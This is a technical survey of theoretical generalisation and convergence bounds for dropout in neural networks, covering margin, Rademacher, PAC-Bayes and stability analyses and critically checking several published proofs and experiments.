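One set of curves, averaged over 50 runs, compares the test accuracy of the full network with that of the sub-networks visited in training. The two are close, but the gap is larger for narrow layers and high dropout rates. A second comparison uses 100 random masks drawn at a dropout rate of 0.8 and follows the same 100 sub-networks through training. As the layer widened from 100 to 100,000 units, these sub-networks came closer to the full network, although each kept only about a fifth of the units in that layer.

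The results agree with the qualitative claim that random sub-networks can do nearly as well as the whole. They are not a test of the theorem, because the setting is so different:

- The network has ten classes and several trained layers, where the theorem has two classes and one trained layer.
- Training uses each image 25 times, while the proof needs a new example at every step.
- Even the widest layer is far narrower than the theorem requires.

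Theorem 4.2 also does not imply that the gap shrinks with width, because additional units do not improve its bound once the width condition holds. Shevchenko and Mondelli's averaging argument does imply a shrinking gap.

The experiments also do not show whether dropout is responsible, because Mianjy and Arora report no network trained without it, which might have tolerated the loss of units just as well. They do not compare a sub-network of 20,000 units with a layer of that size trained from the start, so it is unclear whether the larger layer was needed. The mask affects only one layer, so the convolutional layers that extract the image features remain intact in every sub-network.

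### What is proved under squared loss

*On the Convergence of Shallow Neural Network Training with Randomly Masked Neurons* (Liao and Kyrillidis, 2021) studies the same two-layer ReLU network on a regression problem with bounded labels. Each step uses all n training examples and a new mask. The proof replaces the margin assumption with an older one, that the smallest eigenvalue λ₀ of the kernel matrix H is positive.

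In the lazy regime, a gradient step changes the n outputs by roughly −η times the kernel matrix times the current errors, so the errors shrink in every direction if the matrix's smallest eigenvalue is positive. Dropout changes the matrix at every step because each mask selects different units. The mean of this matrix is qH, whose smallest eigenvalue is μ = qλ₀. Liao and Kyrillidis prove that if the network is wide enough and the weights stay close to their starting values, every mask used in training gives a matrix whose smallest eigenvalue is at least μ/2. Training any of these sub-networks can therefore reduce the errors on all the training examples.

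Let y be the list of labels and u_k the outputs of the rescaled full network after k steps. Their result for dropout is

E‖y − u_k‖² ≤ (1 − ηqμ/4)^k ‖y − u_0‖² + O(1 − q).

The training error therefore falls by a constant factor per step (optimisation theory calls this linear convergence) until it reaches a floor of order 1 − q. The floor comes from the mask noise. If f_b denotes the outputs of the sub-network with mask b, then

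E‖y − f_b‖² = ‖y − u‖² + E‖f_b − u‖².

Even when the full network fits every label exactly, its sub-networks do not, and their gradients keep changing the weights. This problem fades with the logistic loss, because outputs can grow until the noise no longer matters. The squared loss limits this growth because it also penalises outputs that overshoot the labels.

The floor applies to the error summed over n examples, so the error per example is only of order (1 − q)/n. Smaller initial weights would lower the floor further but would require a wider network. Averaging the updates of several sub-networks at each step also lowers it, roughly in proportion to their number. In an experiment with 1,000 images, represented by features from a trained image classifier, Liao and Kyrillidis saw the training error jump whenever they drew new masks and then fall again as the sub-networks trained.

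The required width is again a problem. For K steps and failure probability δ, it is of order n⁵K/(q²μ⁴δ). Because μ = qλ₀, this grows as q⁻⁶, so halving the keep probability multiplies the width by 64. The result for dropout also assumes that K is at most n. With a step size of order μ/n², the guaranteed reduction in the initial error over so few steps is only a fraction of order 1/n. The paper's general theorem allows longer training but requires a width that grows as K³.

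None of this bounds the test error, and Liao and Kyrillidis leave generalisation to future work. The eigenvalue condition alone cannot give such a bound, because it does not depend on the labels and so can hold even when they are random.

### Noise on the inputs

In *Convergence Analysis of Two-Layer Neural Networks under Gaussian Input Masking*, Kolomyaki, Liao and colleagues (2026) multiply each input coordinate by an independent Gaussian number with mean 1 and standard deviation κ, redrawn for every example and step. These numbers are practically never zero, so no inputs are switched off and there is no smaller sub-network. The multiplication also happens before the ReLU, while dropout on hidden units happens after it.

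With dropout on hidden units, the mean output over all masks exactly equals the output of the rescaled network. This equality no longer holds when the noise is inside the ReLU. A unit with w·x = 0 outputs zero without noise. With noise, its input is positive half the time, and its mean output is about 0.4κ‖w ⊙ x‖, where ⊙ is the coordinate-by-coordinate product. Averaging over the noise therefore smooths the corner of the ReLU. Kolomyaki and colleagues show that the expected squared loss is approximately the loss of this smoothed network plus a penalty on the weights proportional to κ².

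The theorem shows that the training loss converges linearly to a floor that depends on κ, but it covers only very weak noise. One of its conditions requires κ to be small compared with |w·x|/‖w ⊙ x‖ for every unit w and training example x. With m Gaussian units and n examples, the smallest of these mn ratios is typically of order 1/(mn), so κ must be about that small. The theorem also requires m to be at least of order n⁴K².

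Their experiments use far stronger noise. On CIFAR-10, a network with one hidden layer of 4,096 units had its best test accuracy at about κ = 0.2, and more noise lowered it. Noise at that level did not improve the test accuracy of a convolutional network. The theorem does not explain the first network's improvement because, like the result of Liao and Kyrillidis, it concerns only the training loss.

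## What do bounds based on weight norms assume and deliver?

Unlike the margin proof, which follows a single training run, an older approach measures how many functions the network could represent. It defines a class of networks that dropout is supposed to select and bounds the Rademacher complexity of that class. Wan and colleagues took this approach in 2013 for DropConnect, a variant of dropout that switches off individual weights instead of units.

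The early papers assume a limit on the size of the weights, while a later one tries to derive a limit from dropout itself.

### Bounds that cap the weights

Gao and Zhou (2014), in *Dropout Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, extended the approach to networks of any depth. They treat the mask as part of the data, so that the complexity is an average over both examples and masks. Their main theorem covers a fully connected network with k hidden layers, in which every input coordinate and every hidden unit stays on with probability q. For ReLU units, it assumes three caps:

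- Every input has length at most B.
- Every unit in the first hidden layer has a weight vector of length at most B₀.
- For every unit fed by hidden layer j, including the output, the absolute values of the incoming weights add up to at most B_j.

The Rademacher complexity of the masked outputs on n examples is then at most

q^((k+1)/2) · B · B₀B₁⋯B_k / √n.

The power of q is easiest to see without a hidden layer, where the output is w·x. A mask keeps each coordinate of x with probability q, so the squared length of the masked input averages q‖x‖². The complexity of linear functions is proportional to the length of their inputs, which gives a factor of √q. Each further layer of masks contributes another √q. At q = 0.5, the total factor is 0.71 without a hidden layer, 0.5 with one and 0.03 with nine. Gao and Zhou describe this as an exponential reduction.

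The product of the caps is also exponential in depth. At q = 0.5, an extra layer multiplies the bound by 0.71 B_j. This shrinks the bound only if the absolute values of each unit's incoming weights add up to less than 1.41. For a unit with 1,000 incoming weights of size 0.05, that sum is 50.

The reduction also depends on not rescaling the masked outputs. The complexity in the theorem falls because masking makes these outputs smaller while the caps stay the same. In practice, dropout divides by q during training or multiplies by q afterwards. Dividing by q at each of the k + 1 masked layers turns the factor q^((k+1)/2) into q^(−(k+1)/2). With one hidden layer and q = 0.5, dropout then doubles the bound instead of halving it.

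The proof for networks with hidden layers also contains an error. It replaces a whole layer by a single unit, on the grounds that a weighted average of functions cannot match random signs better than the best function in it. This step fails because each unit has its own mask, and in a wide layer some unit's mask will match the signs well by luck. It would work if all the units shared one mask. Suppose all inputs are the number 1, all caps are 1, q = 0.5 and n = 100. The theorem gives a complexity of at most 0.05 for one hidden layer of any width, but with 1,000 units the true value is about 0.14. A correct bound needs an extra factor of roughly √(ln m) for width m, which is tolerable. Gao and Zhou (2016) kept this step in the journal version. The error does not affect their result for linear functions.

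### Does dropout enforce the caps?

The caps are a more serious weakness, because the theorem assumes them and dropout does not enforce them. Multiplying the incoming weights of any hidden ReLU unit by 100 and dividing its outgoing weights by 100 leaves the output of every sub-network, and therefore the dropout loss, unchanged. But the smallest B₀ that covers the network can grow by a factor of 100, while B₁ hardly falls if the layer has many other units. A low dropout loss therefore does not guarantee that the product of the caps is small.

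The max-norm constraint enforces B₀ with or without dropout, but it does not limit B₁. In the margin proof's network, each of the m output weights is ±1/√m, so B₁ is √m. The bound therefore grows with width and is useless at the widths the margin proof requires.

Zhai and Wang (2018), in *Adaptive Dropout with Rademacher Complexity Regularization*, bounded the complexity of the mean output over all masks and allowed each unit its own keep probability. In the version that they use for experiments, B_l is the largest single weight in layer l, and S_l is the sum of the keep probabilities of the units that feed the layer. For K classes, L layers of weights and d inputs of size at most 1, the complexity of the loss is at most

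K · 2^L · √(2 ln(2d)/n) · B₁S₁ ⋯ B_L S_L.

For MNIST and one hidden layer of 1,024 units, with q = 0.5 on that layer and no dropout on the inputs, this comes to about 250,000 B₁B₂. Even if no weight exceeded 0.01, the bound would be 25, whereas guessing at random among ten classes gives a loss of 2.3. The scale problem also remains. Halving the hidden layer's keep probabilities and doubling its outgoing weights changes neither the mean output nor the bound.

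Zhai and Wang added the formula to the training loss as a penalty, with a tuned coefficient, rather than using it as a guarantee. They learned the keep probabilities together with the weights. On MNIST, pixels in the centre of the image ended up with high keep probabilities and those near the edge with low ones. They report lower test error than strong baselines on all their image and text data sets. This is evidence that the penalty is useful, but it doesn't make the bound tighter.

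*LocalDrop* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2021) derives a similar penalty from local Rademacher complexity, which counts only functions whose average squared output is below a threshold. The bound depends on the keep probabilities and the smaller singular values of each weight matrix, so the penalty favours low-rank matrices. Most terms of the bound do not shrink with the number of examples unless the threshold does, and *LocalDrop* treats the threshold as a constant, so the guarantee does not improve with more data.

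Chen, Zuo and colleagues (2025) reuse these formulas in *Dropout Prompt Learning*. They apply dropout to the tokens (small pieces of an image or text) in vision-language models, which match images with text. Their method drops important tokens less often than unimportant ones, and they argue in an appendix that this gives a lower Rademacher complexity than dropping all tokens at the same rate. They cite the bounds of Gao and Zhou and of Zhai and Wang, assume that the weights contribute equally under both methods, and compare only the sums of the keep probabilities.

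Chen and colleagues build most of the conclusion into the comparison by setting the uniform keep probability roughly equal to the highest one that their own method uses. Their method then has the smaller sum simply because it drops more tokens. A smaller upper bound also does not imply a smaller complexity, and Zhai and Wang proved their bound for fully connected networks, not for models with attention. The experiments support the method better. Across 15 benchmarks, it did well in several settings, and it beat the earlier method PromptSRC by 2.13% on generalisation to new classes.

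### The penalty that dropout adds

Mianjy and Arora also worked on the class-based approach, with Peter Bartlett and Nathan Srebro. In *Dropout: Explicit Forms and Capacity Control* (Arora, Bartlett and colleagues, 2020), they dropped the caps and asked what dropout itself limits. Their network has m hidden units and one output,

f(x) = Σ u_j a_j(x), with a_j(x) = σ(v_j·x),

and training changes both layers. They use the squared loss (y − f(x))² and the inverted form of dropout, which multiplies each a_j(x) by b_j/q.

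With this loss, the effect of averaging over masks has an exact formula. For example, if a network's two units contribute u₁a₁ = 1 and u₂a₂ = 2 on an input with label y = 3, the full network outputs 3 and has zero loss. With q = 0.5, the four masks are equally likely, and each unit that stays on contributes double.

| Units on | Output | Squared loss |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 9 |
| First only | 2 | 1 |
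| Second only | 4 | 1 |
| Both | 6 | 9 |

The full network fits the label perfectly, but the average loss under dropout is 5, which is the variance of the masked output. Each b_j/q has mean 1 and variance (1 − q)/q, which equals 1 here, so the variance of the output is 1² + 2² = 5.

For a whole training set, let â_j² be the average of a_j(x)² over the examples. The dropout loss is then the ordinary training loss plus the dropout regulariser

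((1 − q)/q) Σ u_j² â_j².

This penalty depends on how the output is divided among the units. If both units in the example contributed 1.5, the network would still output 3, but the penalty would be 4.5 instead of 5. If one unit contributed everything, the penalty would be 9. In general, splitting an output of size s evenly among m units gives a penalty of ((1 − q)/q)s²/m. Arora, Bartlett and colleagues say dropout breaks up co-adaptation in the sense that this penalty discourages networks that depend on a few dominant units.

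The effect of dropout's penalty depends on the architecture. In a linear network with a single output, the penalty has been shown to only shrink the least-squares solution by a constant factor, which changes no predictions when the output's sign determines the class. With ReLU units, dropout can change which function the network learns.

### A small penalty with very large weights

If the inputs are symmetric about zero and their coordinates are uncorrelated with variance 1, the expected penalty is (1 − q)/(2q) times Σ u_j²‖v_j‖². This sum is the squared path norm of the network, which is the sum over all paths from input to output of the squared product of the weights. For such data, dropout would therefore limit the path norm, and earlier work had already bounded the complexity of networks whose path norm is small.

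For general data, limiting the mean square of a unit's output does not limit the norm of its weights. Proposition 1 of Arora, Bartlett and colleagues states that for any number C, there is a distribution over inputs of length 1 and a ReLU unit σ(w·x) whose mean squared output is at most 1 but whose weight vector w is longer than C.

Their example uses inputs in the plane. With a small probability τ, the input is (1, 0). Otherwise it is one of two points whose first coordinate is slightly negative, at −τ/(1 − τ). The unit has w = (1/√τ, 0), so it is active only on the rare input, where it outputs 1/√τ. The mean square of its output is τ · (1/τ) = 1. With τ = 10⁻⁶, the weight vector has length 1,000. (Their proof sets τ = C², which should be a value below 1/C².)

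This example also shows a problem with the training penalty, which is an average over the sample. With 10,000 training examples and τ = 10⁻⁶, the rare input is missing from the sample 99% of the time. The unit is then inactive on every training example, and its empirical penalty is zero however large its weights are. A bound on new data must therefore use the expected activation over the whole distribution, which the training penalty only estimates.

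### From the penalty to a bound

Let a_j² be the expected value of a_j(x)² on fresh data. Arora, Bartlett and colleagues consider all networks for which

Σ |u_j| a_j ≤ α.

Multiplying a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weight by the same number changes neither this sum nor the dropout loss. This avoids the problem the caps had.

They need one assumption on the data. The input distribution is β-retentive, for some β between 0 and 1/2, if

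E[σ(v·x)²] ≥ β E[(v·x)²]

for every vector v. In other words, the ReLU must keep at least a fraction β of the mean square of any linear function of the input. Distributions that are symmetric about zero have β = 1/2, because v·x is positive and negative equally often and by equal amounts.

Let C now be the matrix E[xxᵀ], whose rank is the number of dimensions that the data span. Their Theorem 2 states that the Rademacher complexity of the class is at most

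2α √( rank(C)/(βn) ).

The proof has three steps.

1. Divide each unit by its a_j, so that it has mean square 1. The network is then a combination of such normalised units, with coefficients whose absolute values add up to at most α. Its complexity is therefore at most α times that of a single normalised unit, apart from a factor of 2 for signs.
2. By the retentive assumption, the linear function inside a normalised unit has mean square at most 1/β. Removing the ReLU doesn't reduce the complexity, because the slope of the ReLU is at most 1.
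3. Linear functions with mean square at most 1/β have complexity at most √(rank(C)/(βn)).

The first step is similar to that of Gao and Zhou, but here it is valid because no masks remain. The theorem concerns the full network, and dropout has already had its effect through the penalty.

For a network with outputs clipped to the range from −1 to 1 and labels in the same range, the generalisation gap is then at most about

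16α √( rank(C)/(βn) ) + 12 √( ln(2/δ)/(2n) )

with probability at least 1 − δ. (The exact statement replaces √(rank(C)/n) by a quantity computed from the sample, which is typically about the same size.) For classification, they give a similar bound on the test error, with 8 in place of 16 and 4 in place of 12.

### Where does the factor (1 − q)/q belong?

To connect this bound with dropout, α has to be small when the penalty is small. Write S = Σ u_j² a_j² for the sum without the factor, and R = ((1 − q)/q)S for the expected penalty. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

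Σ |u_j| a_j ≤ √(mS) = √( mqR/(1 − q) ).

Arora, Bartlett and colleagues write √(mR) instead, although they define R with the factor included. Their inequality is wrong for q above 1/2. With two units that each contribute 1.5 and q = 0.8, R is 0.25 × 4.5 = 1.125, so the left-hand side is 3 but √(2R) is 1.5. Without dropout, R would be zero, and the inequality would imply that the network always outputs zero. At q = 1/2 the two versions agree, and at smaller q theirs is true but loose.

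The proof of their lower bound also omits the factor, so the consistent reading is that R means S in both places. The 2021 conference version still has the mismatch. It does not affect the theorem about α, but it changes what the theorem implies about the dropout rate. When the actual penalty R is fixed, the limit on α is proportional to √(q/(1 − q)), so it is 2√(mR) at q = 0.8 and √(mR)/2 at q = 0.2.

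Under this reading, the lower bound shows that the class of networks with S ≤ r has complexity at least of order √(mr · rank(C)/n), so the upper bound is tight up to a constant and the factor 1/√β. The proof uses the identity σ(z) − σ(−z) = z, which lets a ReLU network compute any linear function by pairing units with opposite weight vectors. With S ≤ r, the mean square of that function can be as large as mr/2. For fixed r, the complexity therefore does grow with m. But if m units share the same total output equally, S falls as 1/m and √(mS) stays constant.

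### How restrictive is retentiveness, and how large is the bound?

Raw images don't satisfy the retentive assumption. Pixel values are never negative, so if every entry of v is −1, then v·x is never positive and σ(v·x) is always zero. But (v·x)² is positive for any image that is not completely black, so no β above zero satisfies the assumption.

Arora, Bartlett and colleagues get round this by multiplying each training image by +1 or −1 at random while keeping its label. The new distribution is symmetric, so β = 1/2. But the training loss on the altered images then counts twice in the bound, and the network has to give an image and its negative the same label. In their experiments on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images, the sign changes did not hurt performance.

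For classification after this change, the complexity term is about 23α√(rank(C)/n). A network that outputs values near +1 and −1 on typical inputs has an α of at least about 1, because Σ |u_j| a_j is never less than the average size of the output. The term must be below 1 for the bound to limit an error rate, which requires at least 529 examples for each dimension that the data span. Two classes of MNIST have about 12,000 training images, so the term could be below 1 only if these images, which have 784 pixels each, spanned no more than 22 dimensions.

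α must also be estimated, because it depends on the unknown distribution. In the conference version, Arora, Bartlett and colleagues (2021) suggest estimating the penalty on held-out data, as they do in their experiments. But anyone with held-out data can measure the test error directly, with much less uncertainty than this bound allows. The theorem is therefore more useful for showing which quantity matters than for certifying a particular network.

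Another approach compares the population loss with the dropout loss instead of the ordinary training loss. *Dropout Training, Data-dependent Regularization, and Generalization Bounds* (Mou, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) does this with a form of Rademacher complexity that subtracts the variance caused by the mask. According to Arora, Bartlett and colleagues, its bounds do not depend on the weight norms but require bounded outputs. The dropout loss includes the penalty, which does not vanish as the sample grows and is 5 in the two-unit example even though the network fits the label exactly. Such a bound would show that the ordinary gap falls as 1/√n only if the dropout rate also fell as 1/√n.

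### Results on film ratings

The same approach applies to matrix completion, the task of filling in a large table from a few known entries. Arora, Bartlett and colleagues tested it on MovieLens, which has 10 million ratings of 11,000 films by 72,000 users. The model gives each user and each film a list of m numbers and predicts a rating as the inner product of the user's list and the film's list. Dropout sets the same random positions to zero in both lists.

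The penalty again has an explicit form. Its smallest expected value over all ways to write a given table as such a product, leaving out the factor (1 − q)/q, is 1/m times the square of the weighted trace norm. This norm is the sum of the table's singular values after its rows and columns are weighted by how often they appear. Penalising it favours tables of low rank. If the squared norm is at most α and there are D users, the gap is at most of order √(αD ln(D)/n). The published theorem states a constant of 8, but the proof gets it by omitting an unspecified constant from an earlier result.

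The next table gives the root-mean-square error on test ratings, averaged over 50 runs, for three values of m. It compares dropout with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), both at the end of training and at its best step.

| m | SGD, last step | SGD, best step | q = 0.9 | q = 0.8 | q = 0.7 | q = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.8041 | 0.7938 | 0.7805 | 0.7850 | 0.7991 | 0.8186 |
| 70 | 0.8315 | 0.7897 | 0.7899 | 0.7771 | 0.7763 | 0.7833 |
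| 190 | 0.8473 | 0.7844 | 0.8069 | 0.7879 | 0.7772 | 0.7720 |

At m = 70, dropout with a rate of 0.3 has an error of 0.7763, compared with 0.7897 for SGD at its best step. Choosing that step by looking at the test set gives SGD an advantage it would not have in practice. Picking the best of four dropout rates from the same table gives dropout a smaller advantage of the same kind. With a rate of 0.1, dropout does no better than SGD at its best step.

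Larger models need more dropout. The best rate was 0.1 for m = 30 and 0.4 for m = 190. Higher rates also increased the training error and reduced the gap between training and test error, as expected from a stronger penalty. The test error was lowest at a rate that balanced these two effects.

### Results on handwritten digits

The neural-network experiments used two-layer ReLU networks trained to tell the MNIST digits 4 and 7 apart, with dropout rates of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Every network reached 100% training accuracy. At every width tested, a higher dropout rate gave a smaller generalisation gap. The gap grew with width, and the curves for α/√n were in the same order as those for the gap.

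They also measured how evenly the products |u_j|a_j were spread across the units, using a ratio that is 1 if all the products are equal and 1/√m if only one is nonzero. Higher dropout rates gave a more even spread. Plain SGD also gave a fairly even spread, so dropout is not the only cause.

A further experiment used convolutional networks on all ten classes of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with dropout on the top hidden layer. The gap again correlated with the complexity measure, although the theorem doesn't cover such networks.

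These results support the idea that α tracks the gap. They do not test the size of the bound, because α/√n leaves out the constants, the rank and β. The dropout rate also affects both α and the gap, so the two could be correlated even if α does not cause the smaller gap.

### Comparison with the margin proof

This approach has very different conditions from the margin proof. It assumes no margin, so the labels may be noisy and the classes may overlap. The bound holds at any width and any step size, no matter how often training reuses the same examples, and it covers networks in which both layers change during training.

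In the earlier example, inputs are uniform on the unit circle and labelled by the sign of the first coordinate x₁. The margin is zero, so the margin theorem gives no bound. But the data are symmetric and span two dimensions, so β = 1/2 and the complexity term for classification is 16α/√n.

Two ReLU units can compute f(x) = t·x₁, for which α = t. After clipping, the squared loss is about 0.21/t, since only inputs close to the boundary contribute. With a million examples, t = 3.6 makes the two terms about equal, and the bound on the test error is 12% at 95% confidence. With more data, t can be larger, and the bound tends to zero.

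The theorem's weakness is that it doesn't show that dropout training finds a network with both a small training loss and a small α. Like any class-wide bound, it limits the generalisation gap but not the training loss. The margin proof does show that training succeeds, and its error bound falls as 1/T for T examples, up to logarithmic factors, instead of 1/√n. The margin bound also barely depends on the dimension of the data, while the class-based bound depends directly on the rank.

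## What do PAC-Bayes, stability and information-theoretic bounds assume?

A PAC-Bayes bound depends on how far training moves a probability distribution over networks. A stability bound depends on how much a single training example can change the result, and an information-theoretic bound depends on how much the trained weights reveal about the examples. None of the three needs separable data, as the margin proof does, or a limit on the network's weights or activations, as the bounds based on weight norms do.

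### A PAC-Bayes bound with dropout

PAC-Bayes theory (PAC is "probably approximately correct") concerns a randomised predictor, which draws new weights from a distribution Q for every prediction. Q, the posterior, may depend on the training data in any way. The analyst must fix the prior P, another distribution over weights, before seeing the data. The theory uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) to measure how much Q differs from P. This is the average of ln(Q(w)/P(w)) over weights w drawn from Q, and it is zero when Q = P.

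Let R(Q) be the expected loss of the randomised predictor on fresh data and R̂(Q) its expected loss on the n training examples. McAllester (2013), in *A PAC-Bayesian Tutorial with A Dropout Bound*, starts from the following inequality. Fix a constant λ > 1/2 in advance (it has nothing to do with the λ of the margin proof). If the loss always lies between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

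R(Q) ≤ [ R̂(Q) + (λ/n)( KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) ) ] / (1 − 1/(2λ)).

Dropout enters through the choice of Q and P. Given a trained weight vector Θ, McAllester's posterior keeps each coordinate with probability q and adds a standard Gaussian number to it. It sets the other coordinates to zero. The prior follows the same recipe with Θ = 0. The divergence is then easy to compute:

1. The mask has the same distribution under Q and P, so it contributes nothing.
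2. A dropped coordinate is zero under both, so it also contributes nothing.
3. A kept coordinate is Gaussian with variance 1 under both, but its mean is Θ_i under Q and 0 under P. This contributes Θ_i²/2.
4. Each coordinate survives with probability q, so KL(Q‖P) = q‖Θ‖²/2.

Dropout therefore multiplies the weight-norm term by q. With n = 10,000, ‖Θ‖² = 1,000, λ = 2, δ = 0.05 and a training error of 5%, the bound on the error is 20% without dropout and 13% at q = 0.5.

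McAllester's masks act on individual weights, but the result is the same if all the weights of a unit share one mask value. Ordinary dropout does not include the Gaussian noise, but the bound needs it because the divergence would otherwise be infinite for any nonzero Θ.

The comparison between 20% and 13% assumes that dropout changes neither Θ nor the training error. McAllester expects extreme dropout rates to increase the training loss, and one can estimate the effect for a linear classifier whose input x has many coordinates of similar size. The mask reduces the mean of the output from Θ·x to qΘ·x, but the standard deviation due to the Gaussian noise only falls from ‖x‖ to about √q‖x‖, so the output becomes noisier relative to its mean. To restore the original ratio, Θ has to grow by a factor of 1/√q, which makes q‖Θ‖² equal to the original ‖Θ‖² and removes the saving. The mask also adds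 noise of its own.

### The randomised predictor and the network used in practice

The PAC-Bayes bound covers a predictor that draws a mask and Gaussian noise for each prediction, but dropout uses the rescaled full network at test time. The margin proof connects the two with Jensen's inequality, which requires a convex loss. PAC-Bayes requires a bounded loss, and a convex function of an unrestricted output cannot be bounded unless it is constant, so Jensen's inequality cannot be used here.

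With two classes, a majority vote over many draws has at most twice the error of the randomised predictor, because the vote is wrong only where at least half the draws are wrong. This bound does not apply to the rescaled network, which averages outputs instead of counting votes. In the earlier example, a quarter of the sub-networks are so badly wrong that they outweigh the rest, so the rescaled network is always wrong, while the randomised predictor is wrong only a quarter of the time.

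### Correlated weights

Dropout might also reduce the divergence indirectly, by changing how training moves the weights. Jin, Yi and colleagues (2022), in *Weight Expansion*, use a Gaussian prior centred on the initial weights W₀ and a Gaussian posterior centred on the trained weights W. Every weight has variance σ² under both, but weights in the same layer may be correlated under the posterior. The divergence is then

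KL(Q‖P) = ½ Σ ( ‖W − W₀‖²/σ² + ln(1/vol) ),

where the sum runs over the layers and vol is the determinant of a layer's correlation matrix. It equals 1 if the weights are uncorrelated and 0 if some of them determine others. For two weights with correlation 0.8, vol is 0.36 and the logarithm is 1.02. Halving the correlation raises vol to 0.84 and cuts the logarithm to 0.17.

Jin and colleagues prove that dropout multiplies the correlation between the gradient updates of different units by at most q. They prove this for a single training step, modelling dropout as random factors applied to the updates. For whole training runs they rely on experiments, in which dropout networks had a larger weight volume.

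The link to generalisation is weaker than it appears from the formula. The PAC-Bayes inequality holds for every Q, so an analyst can always choose a posterior with uncorrelated weights, which makes the logarithm zero with or without dropout. A correlated posterior is worth considering only if it gives a lower training loss.

### A prior over masks

Dhayalkar applies PAC-Bayes to the masks alone. Q is the distribution over sub-networks of the trained network that dropout produces, and P is a fixed distribution over masks, such as the uniform one. The stated bound is

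R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

Here the prior P depends on the training data, which the standard PAC-Bayes theorem does not allow. The distribution over dropout masks is fixed in advance, but a mask defines a predictor only when applied to a set of weights, and both P and the posterior Q apply it to the trained weights.

For example, suppose a wide network is trained with dropout on 60,000 examples with random binary labels until nearly all its sub-networks reproduce the labels. If P uses the same keep probability as Q, the divergence is zero and the formula gives a bound of 0.005 on the gap at δ = 0.05. The true gap is about 0.5, because the network does no better than chance on new examples.

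The experiments have further problems. Dhayalkar keeps weights with probability 0.8, compares this with a uniform prior and reports a divergence of "effectively zero", but the divergence is 0.193 per mask value. The fully connected MNIST network has about 930,000 weights, each with its own mask value, so the total divergence is about 180,000 and the square-root term in the bound is about 1.2. The bound also requires losses between 0 and 1, but one network had a measured test loss of 3.11. The computed bound was slightly above the measured test loss in all four experiments, but that does not show that the theorem is valid.

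There are two ways to repair the argument. One is to include the weights in the prior and posterior, as McAllester does, and add a term to the bound that grows with their distance from the prior. The other is to train the weights used in the prior on separate data.

### MAGDrop and its certificate

Safder and Kim (2025, revised 2026), in *MAGDrop*, take the second approach. Their method adds Gaussian noise to the weights of the network's last layer instead of switching units off, as ordinary dropout does. Units that have recently had large gradients get slightly less noise. This adjustment changes the noise variance by at most 5% in either direction.

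The certified version works as follows on CIFAR-10, whose 50,000 training images they split into two halves.

1. Train the whole network on the first half, without noise.
2. Freeze everything and choose 50 random directions in the space of the last layer's 6,000 weights. The prior is a Gaussian distribution over movements in these directions.
3. Use the second half to adjust the mean and variance of those movements, which gives the posterior.
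4. Measure the randomised predictor's error on the second half and compute the bound.

The prior depends only on the first half, so the theorem applies to the second half. On that second half, the randomised predictor had an error of 17.1%. The divergence was 10.8, which gave a bound on the test error of 18.8% at 90% confidence, far below the 90% error of guessing among ten classes. With noise on all 6,000 weights, the divergence was 8,625 and the bound was 44%. On a second network architecture, the 50-direction version gave a bound of 20%.

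Nearly all the improvement over 44% came from restricting the noise to a few directions, not from adapting the noise level to each direction. The bound was 19.4% with the same noise level in every direction, 18.6% with random levels, and 18.4% when Safder and Kim shuffled the adaptive levels among the directions.

The certificate covers only the randomised predictor. The network that uses the mean weights classified 82.3% of the 10,000 test images correctly, compared with 83.7% for the baseline. By Hoeffding's inequality, a fixed network with 82.3% test accuracy has a true error of at most 18.8% with 90% confidence, so an ordinary test set gives an equally tight bound for the network in use. Safder and Kim also trained large networks on ImageNet, whose accuracy was within 0.1 percentage points of the baselines, but computed no bound for them.

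### Stability under the replacement of one example

Stability bounds apply directly to the trained network. A randomised training procedure is ε-uniformly stable if replacing any one example in any training set of size n changes the trained network's expected loss on any test example by at most ε. The expected generalisation gap is then also at most ε, because a training example has the same distribution as a fresh one, so its loss can be unusually low only to the extent that training on it changed the network.

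Hardt, Recht and Singer (2016), in *Train faster, generalize better*, bound ε for stochastic gradient descent. They assume that the gradient of the loss has length at most L and that the loss is β-smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most β times the distance moved. For a convex loss and step sizes η_t ≤ 2/β,

ε ≤ (2L²/n) Σ η_t.

The proof runs training on two data sets that differ in one example, using the same random choices for both. At each step, both runs use the same example with probability 1 − 1/n, and because the loss is convex, the step does not move their weights further apart. With probability 1/n they use the example that differs, which adds at most 2η_t L to the distance between the weights. The expected distance at the end is therefore at most (2L/n) Σ η_t, and multiplying this by L bounds the expected difference in loss. With L = 1, a constant step size of 0.01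 and five passes over the data, the bound on the gap is 0.1 for any n.

Hardt and colleagues model dropout as a random operator D that acts on the gradient and satisfies E‖Dv‖ = s‖v‖ for every vector v. They call s the dropout rate, but it is the fraction of the gradient's length that remains, so s = 1 means no dropout. They conclude that all their bounds hold with sL in place of L.

That conclusion needs some corrections. Only one of the two factors of L comes from the size of the updates, so the convex bound improves by a factor of s rather than s². For a mask with keep probability q, E‖Dv‖ depends on v. It equals q‖v‖ if v has one nonzero coordinate, and is close to √q‖v‖ if v has many of similar size. The safe value is √q, or about 0.71 at q = 0.5. A masked gradient step can also push two runs apart even when the loss is convex. But the squared distance between them, averaged over masks,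 does not grow if η_t ≤ 2/β, so the proof still holds.

In the numerical example, masking the gradient with q = 0.5 reduces the bound from 0.1 to 0.07. But each update is, on average, half the original gradient step. If training takes twice as many steps to compensate, the bound rises to 0.14.

The larger problem is that Hardt and colleagues assume dropout masks the gradient of the full network, whereas real dropout computes the gradient of a sub-network's loss. The two can be quite different. In the earlier two-unit example, the full network fits its label exactly, so its gradient is zero and stays zero under any mask, but under dropout three of the four masks would still change the weights. Maass and Chizat's 2026 result gives conditions under which the difference becomes negligible in large residual networks.

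### Stability for neural networks

The loss of a neural network is not convex in its weights, so the two runs can also drift apart on shared examples, which is why stability proofs usually need the shrinking steps described earlier. Hardt and colleagues require η_t ≤ c/t for some constant c. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, then after T steps

ε ≤ (1 + 1/(βc))/(n − 1) · (2cL²)^(1/(βc+1)) · T^(βc/(βc+1)).

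The proof uses the fact that training usually takes many steps before it meets the example that differs. By then the steps are small.

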